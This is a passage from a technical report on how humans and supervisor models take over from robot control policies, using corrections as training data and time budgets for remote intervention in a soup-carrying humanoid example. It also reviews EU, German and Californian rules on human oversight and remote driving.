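The supervisor raised the policy's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5% over 200 scenes. With the supervisor, the robot completed 37 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but failed 11 that the policy had completed. Most of these 11 failures involved a takeover. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In another two, the first takeover used about half the time allowed for the task.

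Only 20 of the 65 runs with a takeover succeeded, so taking control is often not enough to save the task. In five cases, the policy could not find or select its target after it regained control. Runs in which the model only reworded the instruction succeeded more often (19 of 31), but takeovers usually followed harder failures, so the difference doesn't show that rewording is the better remedy for the same problem.

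These rules would need changes for a person supervising a real robot. Waiting for the model's answers took up 87% of the running time, and the simulated kitchen stood still during those waits. The time limits are still useful because they force the supervisor to check whether a takeover is working.

Shen and colleagues also calculate when a supervisor does more good than harm. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, s the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues and r the share of its successes that survive supervision. The supervisor at least breaks even if

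r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b

In the experiment, the policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of runs (b), and takeover rescued 43.5% of the runs it would have failed (s). To avoid lowering the overall success rate, takeover had to preserve at least 68% of the runs that would have succeeded anyway (r), and it preserved 90%. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the same rescue rate requires r to be almost 98%. Unnecessary takeovers can therefore do more damage when the policy is better. The same arithmetic applies when a human operator takes over.

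### Corrections as training data

Companies can also use takeovers to improve the policy. In a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, people correct the policy in situations that its own mistakes have created. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include these situations, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into them. Developers add the corrections to the earlier training data and train the policy again.

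Li and colleagues added one hour of corrections to 20 hours of demonstrations. Over three long tasks, the resulting policies did 19% better on average than policies trained with an extra hour of ordinary teleoperation. Corrections made in copilot mode generally helped more than full takeovers, perhaps because they stayed closer to what the policy would have done by itself. This favors copilot mode for collecting data, but it doesn't show that it is better for rescuing a task that is going wrong.

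Zhu and colleagues found that 50 corrections raised a robot's success rate at passing a marker pen between its hands from 10% to 65% in 20 trials. Another 50 raised it only to 70%. Corrections raised the success rate more than an equal number of extra demonstrations did, although collecting 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of work and collecting 100 demonstrations took only two hours. In a box-opening task, Lin and colleagues reported an increase from 70% to 90% after adding ten short recoveries, but this is a difference of two successes in ten trials and could easily be chance.

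Copying corrections worked much less well in *ROVE*, where a humanoid erased marks from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. A policy trained to imitate all the corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the robot's hand back or spent time getting used to its pose. The policy learned these habits along with the useful parts of the corrections.

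*ROVE* therefore divides each episode into the policy's attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. A second network, the critic, estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. Training then marks the 30% of action chunks that bring the most progress as good examples, whether they came from a person or the policy. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% with the toaster (30 trials).

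In training, the critic also receives a penalty for each episode that needed a takeover. With other settings equal, applying the penalty at the start of the takeover instead of after the operator had adapted reduced success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. The difference is three trials in 20, so the best timing remains uncertain.

The difference between these studies may come partly from how they transferred control. Zhu and colleagues moved the robot back to a point before its mistake and aligned the operator's hand before the handover, so their recordings contain less fumbling. Li and colleagues removed the jump at the handover. The operators in *ROVE* had to match a whole humanoid body and start from a state close to failure, which is nearer to a real rescue.

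Developers can also learn from the decision to take over, even if the correction that follows is clumsy. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* records each press of the takeover pedal and uses it to train the policy to avoid risky situations. But operators often step in late, so the mistake may have happened several seconds before the press.

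## What a safe takeover requires in design and in law

Operators often step in late, so before selling a robot, its maker should decide which failures a remote operator could prevent. For each failure, the maker can compare the time available with the time a slow response would take.

### The time-budget procedure

The maker begins with a list of failures. The list should include mistakes that the policy would not notice, such as choosing the wrong object, and problems that an override could cause, such as a link that breaks during a takeover. For each failure, the maker estimates the time from the first sign to the harm, then subtracts the time that the remedy itself takes. The result is the latest useful start, the last moment at which a remedy can begin and still work. A remote person can avert the failure only if

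t_alarm + t_video + t_human + t_command < t_harm − t_remedy

Here t_alarm is the time the robot takes to raise an alarm, or zero if the operator is already watching, and t_human is the operator's response time after the picture or alarm arrives.

Each term on the left should be a slow value, such as one that only 1% of cases exceed, rather than a median. Adding these values is somewhat pessimistic, because the long delays seldom all occur together. But they aren't independent, since one congested network can delay both the video and the commands.

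If the inequality does not hold even for an operator who is watching, the robot has to handle the failure itself. If it holds and one instruction is enough, a remote person can stop or advise the robot. Direct control needs more time, because in the crossover model each correction takes about 4.6 times the total delay. A robot can sometimes gain time by putting down what it is carrying, and the maker then repeats the calculation from that safer state.

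### A humanoid carrying hot soup

A household humanoid might carry an open pan of hot soup to the table at 0.5 m/s. If its link to the operator takes 250 ms in each direction, the same as Waymo's median latency from its centres abroad, a remote response reaches the robot half a second after an event even when the operator reacts instantly.

For a simple emergency, the best available comparison is the drivers who braked at a conspicuous red stop sign. If their response times follow a log-normal curve, the measured average and spread imply that the slowest 1% took more than 1.6 seconds. This is a low estimate for an operator, because a stop sign needs no interpretation. For a mistake that takes some thought, the remote truck drivers are a better guide. They averaged 2.9 seconds when watching and 8.2 when reading. If the standard deviation is 0.4 times the average, as assumed earlier, their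 slowest 1% would take more than 6.6 seconds when watching and 18.7 when reading.

In this table and the next, M marks a measured number, C a calculated one and A an assumption. The calculated numbers also depend on the assumptions described in the text.

| Failure | Latest useful start | Slow remote command arrives | Robot's own remedy begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stumble leaves the robot leaning by 3° | 0.23 s (C) | 2.1 s (C) | 0.02 s (A) |
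| The pan slips, and soup spills after 1 s | 0.9 s (A) | 2.1 s (C) | 0.05 s (A) |
| A child 2 m away runs towards the robot | 0.3 s (C) | 2.1 s (C) | 0.2 s (A) |
| The robot is about to pour soup into a thin plastic cup | 7.7 s (A) | 7.1 s if watching, 19.2 s if on call (C) | Never, because it has not noticed |

The stumble calculation uses the same pendulum model and dimensions as before. After 0.23 seconds, the robot can no longer recover its balance with its ankles alone. The link delay is twice as long, so no operator could react in time. The robot has to catch itself with a step while keeping the pan level or tipping it away from people.

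When the pan slips, an operator with a simple visual reaction time of 0.25 seconds could get a command to the robot in 0.75 seconds, just before the deadline. But the drivers at the stop sign would have been too late even at their average of 1.4 seconds. The robot should therefore tighten its grip as soon as its fingers detect the slip, lower the pan onto the nearest clear surface and only then ask for help.

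If the child runs at 2 m/s, the two meet after 0.8 seconds, and the robot needs about half a second to finish its step and stand still. It can stop in time, but the child may still run into the pan, so the robot also has to turn the pan away. A lid would make this failure and the previous two much less dangerous.

For the plastic cup, a watching operator would meet the deadline with 0.6 seconds to spare. That margin is too small, because the truck drivers were responding to a vehicle that had stopped and requested them, whereas nothing here alerts the operator to look closely. An on-call operator would be far too late. The robot can remove the deadline by putting the pan down and asking before it pours any hot liquid, even when its policy's confidence is high. An answer after 19 seconds is then soon enough. This requires one question per pour, though someone in the room could answer most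 of them.

The robot is therefore responsible for the first response to the stumble, the slip and the child, and an adviser is responsible for the choice of cup. Nobody should steer the pan directly over this link, because a reaction time of 0.25 seconds brings the total delay to 0.75 seconds, and each correction would take about 3.5 seconds. Direct control becomes useful once the pan is on the worktop, for example to free an arm caught on a cupboard handle.

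Some of these results depend on the assumptions more than others. If the soup took three seconds to spill instead of one, a watching operator could order a tighter grip in time. But an operator could stop the robot before it met the child only if the child were about 6.5 metres away when first visible, which is further than most kitchens allow.

### Requirements for each kind of override

The table below lists what each kind of override needs. Requirements without a letter are design judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

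| Requirement | Stop | Remote assistance | Shared control | Direct teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the equipment may add | 1.1 s in the plastic-cup case (C) | Several seconds, if the robot is safe while it waits (A) | Under 0.3 s (M for driving, A for humanoids) | 0.40 s if a correction may take 3 s (C) |
| View | The robot and everyone near it, at 10 or more images a second (M) | A sharp picture of the object in question | Head and wrist cameras, with stereo | The same, and about 120° wide (A) |
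| Force cues | None | None | A buzz when the grip slips | A buzz and a compliant arm; true force feedback only at delays up to about 20 ms (A) |
| Trigger | The operator, or anyone in the room | The robot's question before a step it can't undo | Repeated failure with nobody in danger | The operator confirms readiness while the robot stands still |
| Transfer | None; the robot keeps its balance and grip | The robot checks the answer and makes a new plan | The operator moves the arm while the policy keeps the grip | The robot deletes queued actions, and finger commands continue from the policy's last one |
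| Fallback if the link fails | Complete the stop and put the load down | Keep waiting | Hold still, then put the load down | A separate onboard controller puts the load down |

All four also need protection against old pictures. A watchdog can't detect that an operator is steering by a frozen image. Each command could carry the time when the camera took the picture the operator was looking at. The robot could then reject a steering command based on a picture more than, say, half a second old. It should accept a stop command however old the picture, since an unnecessary stop does little harm if the robot stays upright and keeps hold of the pan.

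### Acceptance tests

A maker can test the arrangement with lukewarm coloured water in place of soup and padded dummies in place of children. For driverless vehicles, *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Scherwey, 2026) describes requirements for remote operation that cover network failures and faulty sensors, and another 193 requirements on cybersecurity. The project checked them in scenarios, on a test track and through penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. A humanoid needs all of these checks, and they must also include its operators.

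Testers should add delay and loss to the link. For the soup robot, they could raise the latency from 250 ms to 500 and then 1,000 ms each way, and freeze the video while commands still get through. They should also cut the link while the robot is mid-step, while it is pouring, and during the first second of a takeover. The robot passes if it reaches a safe state every time with the water still in the pan, whatever the operator does.

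Surprise takeovers are harder to test, because people soon learn to expect them. The operators should be in the middle of an ordinary shift and not know whether a failure will come that day. Some should be newly trained or just back from a holiday. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of takeovers come too late, the maker needs 299 consecutive takeovers with none late, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If each operator can be surprised only three times, the test needs 100 operators, and even then three results from the same person are not fully independent. An unanswered alert must count as a late takeover. Testers should also include tasks that the policy would have completed alone, to find out how often an unnecessary takeover spoils one.

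The San Francisco power cut is a good model for simultaneous calls. If 1,000 robots request help at once, 20 operators are on duty and each call takes two minutes, the last robot waits more than an hour and a half. No affordable number of staff would reduce that to a few seconds. The test should therefore check whether a robot can wait that long without doing harm. It can if the pan is on a worktop, but not if it is still holding the pan over someone's lap.

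Testers can make hand-backs fail by moving the cup or switching off the light just before the operator returns control. They can also break the link after the operator lets go but before the policy has a new plan. In each case, the robot should keep hold of its load, detect that the policy has no valid plan and call the operator again. After a second failed hand-back, it should put the load down and stop trying to resume. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth between the operator and the policy while the robot is still holding the soup.

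### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current wording). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, override or disregard its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

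The article gives no response time, latency or field of view. It requires measures in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, so a maker that relies on a person to deal with certain failures has to show that the person could make a difference in them. A time budget would be good evidence of this, but a stop button would be weak evidence if its operator normally needed eight seconds to press it and the harm took one second. The article also refers to a safe state, which suits humanoids better than a simple power cut would.

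A recital in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, goes somewhat further. It recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". It also says overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the role.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the other EU product laws listed in Annex I. Whether a household humanoid counts as high-risk will depend largely on which product law applies to it.

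### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the law that covers remote supervision of robots most fully. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It may not cover the soup robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with a wireless link is radio equipment, so the regulation would not apply to it if the authorities regarded it as a household appliance. The regulation would presumably apply to the same robot if it were built for hotel kitchens.

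For machines that it does cover, the regulation requires makers to design out hazards where they can, then add protection against those that remain, and then warn users about the rest, so a lid on the pan comes before an alarm. Makers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account the principle of avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Having someone watch a reliable robot for hours in case it fails would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

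Under the regulation, a driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may guide it by remote control, while a supervisor oversees an autonomous mobile machine from a distance without watching it all the time. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. On this reading, telling a robot which cup to use goes beyond supervision. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations and give a complete and accurate view of its operation and surroundings, which a single camera in the robot's head could hardly provide. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when following the supervisor's orders.

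One of these rules requires that the supervisor's actions, including the stop, be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area. If a maker applied this literally, a frozen picture would disable the remote stop when the operator might badly need it.

Several other requirements match problems described in earlier sections:

- The failure of a network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding.
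- An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. This leaves room for a humanoid to kneel or put down a pan.
- When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. An owner with a phone app and a remote operator therefore could not steer the robot at the same time.
- For self-learning systems, makers must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.

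The rules on stopping fit a walking robot less well. The regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a time set by the maker. A humanoid that froze in mid-step would fall and drop the pan, which the regulation also forbids. Its maker would therefore have to interpret "immediately" as the fastest stop that keeps the robot upright.

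Makers often show that they meet such broad legal requirements by following a technical standard. ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots and the workplaces that use them, sets numerical limits, such as a maximum speed of 250 mm a second when a worker moves a robot manually at reduced speed. But that limit protects someone standing near the robot with a hand-held control, and the standard does not apply to consumer products. ISO 25785-1, which will cover robots that must actively balance to stay upright, is unfinished and also excludes homes.

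### Germany's limits for remote driving

Germany has set much more precise limits, but only for road vehicles. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) allows people to drive vehicles remotely on approved routes from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. It is the first legal framework for testing such vehicles on public roads, according to the German Aerospace Center's *Remote Driving*.

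The ordinance sets a threshold of 0.2 seconds for the video delay and the command delay combined. It defines when each delay starts and ends, which many robot developers do not do. Video delay runs from when the camera records an image to when the full image appears on the screen. Command delay runs from when the driver uses a control to when the command reaches the vehicle's actuators, so it excludes the time the brakes or steering take to respond.

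If the total delay L exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down to

v_new = v × 0.2/L

so that the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds at its earlier speed. At 80 km/h, the maximum for remote driving, a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the permitted speed to 64 km/h. If the delay persists, the calculation starts again from the new speed, which gives 51 km/h and then 41. For the soup robot, with half a second of delay, the first step would cut the walking speed from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s.

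Other requirements concern what the driver perceives. For cars and vans, the driver must have a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. The control station must play sound from around the vehicle, with no way to switch it off, and its controls must help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. The display must show the current delay and the stopping distance, including the distance covered during the delay.

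The ordinance reduces the problem of the unprepared operator by controlling when remote driving may start. The vehicle must first complete a self-check at a standstill. The driver must pass a breath-alcohol test before the shift, log in and confirm that they are ready, and may drive only one vehicle at a time. If the link breaks or the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. If the driver stops paying attention, it gives a warning before stopping. Because these rules prevent most surprise takeovers, they are of little help to a designer who needs an operator to manage one.

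Another rule worth copying in humanoids is that the vehicle must have an emergency braking system that is functionally separate from the system that brings it to a safe stop.

The German insurers' association, GDV, criticised a draft of the ordinance for describing the driver's interface too generally. It wanted the text to name existing ergonomic standards as a minimum, and warned that a remote driver might otherwise be blamed for the effects of a badly designed control station. The operator of a household robot could likewise be blamed for failing to notice a slipping pan because the robot's hand blocks the view.

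### American rules on remote operators

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. It argues that the requirements should be much stricter for vehicles with nobody on board than for those with a safety driver. A similar distinction would make sense for robots, because a humanoid in a laboratory has an engineer beside it, while a child may be the only person near one in a home.

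California adopted new rules in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that its definitions of a remote driver and a remote assistant now follow SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary. Companies must also describe their safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The department does not require a particular standard for the safety case because it recognises that no single standard covers automated driving.

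The rules also change what companies report about takeovers in testing. Companies used to report every time a vehicle left autonomous mode. Now they report a test driver's takeover only if it followed a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. The department says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and they did include many routine and precautionary takeovers. But a regulator can't judge from a count alone whether people take over in time. It also needs to know how long each takeover took and what happened next.

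California does set one response time, requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, Political Bytes (2026) reports. That should help a firefighter who needs someone to move a stationary car, but it would be far too slow for a failure in progress. The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations and operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Limiting fleet size could help if a company had too few operators for a citywide power cut.

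None of these American or German rules applies to a kitchen robot, and copying their numbers would not be enough. Even if the soup robot met Germany's threshold of 0.2 seconds, a slow response to the slipping pan would arrive after 1.8 seconds, twice the time available. A better rule would require makers to publish how much time there is to avert each serious failure, say who or what must do so, and prove with surprise tests that even the slowest 1% of responses arrive in time.
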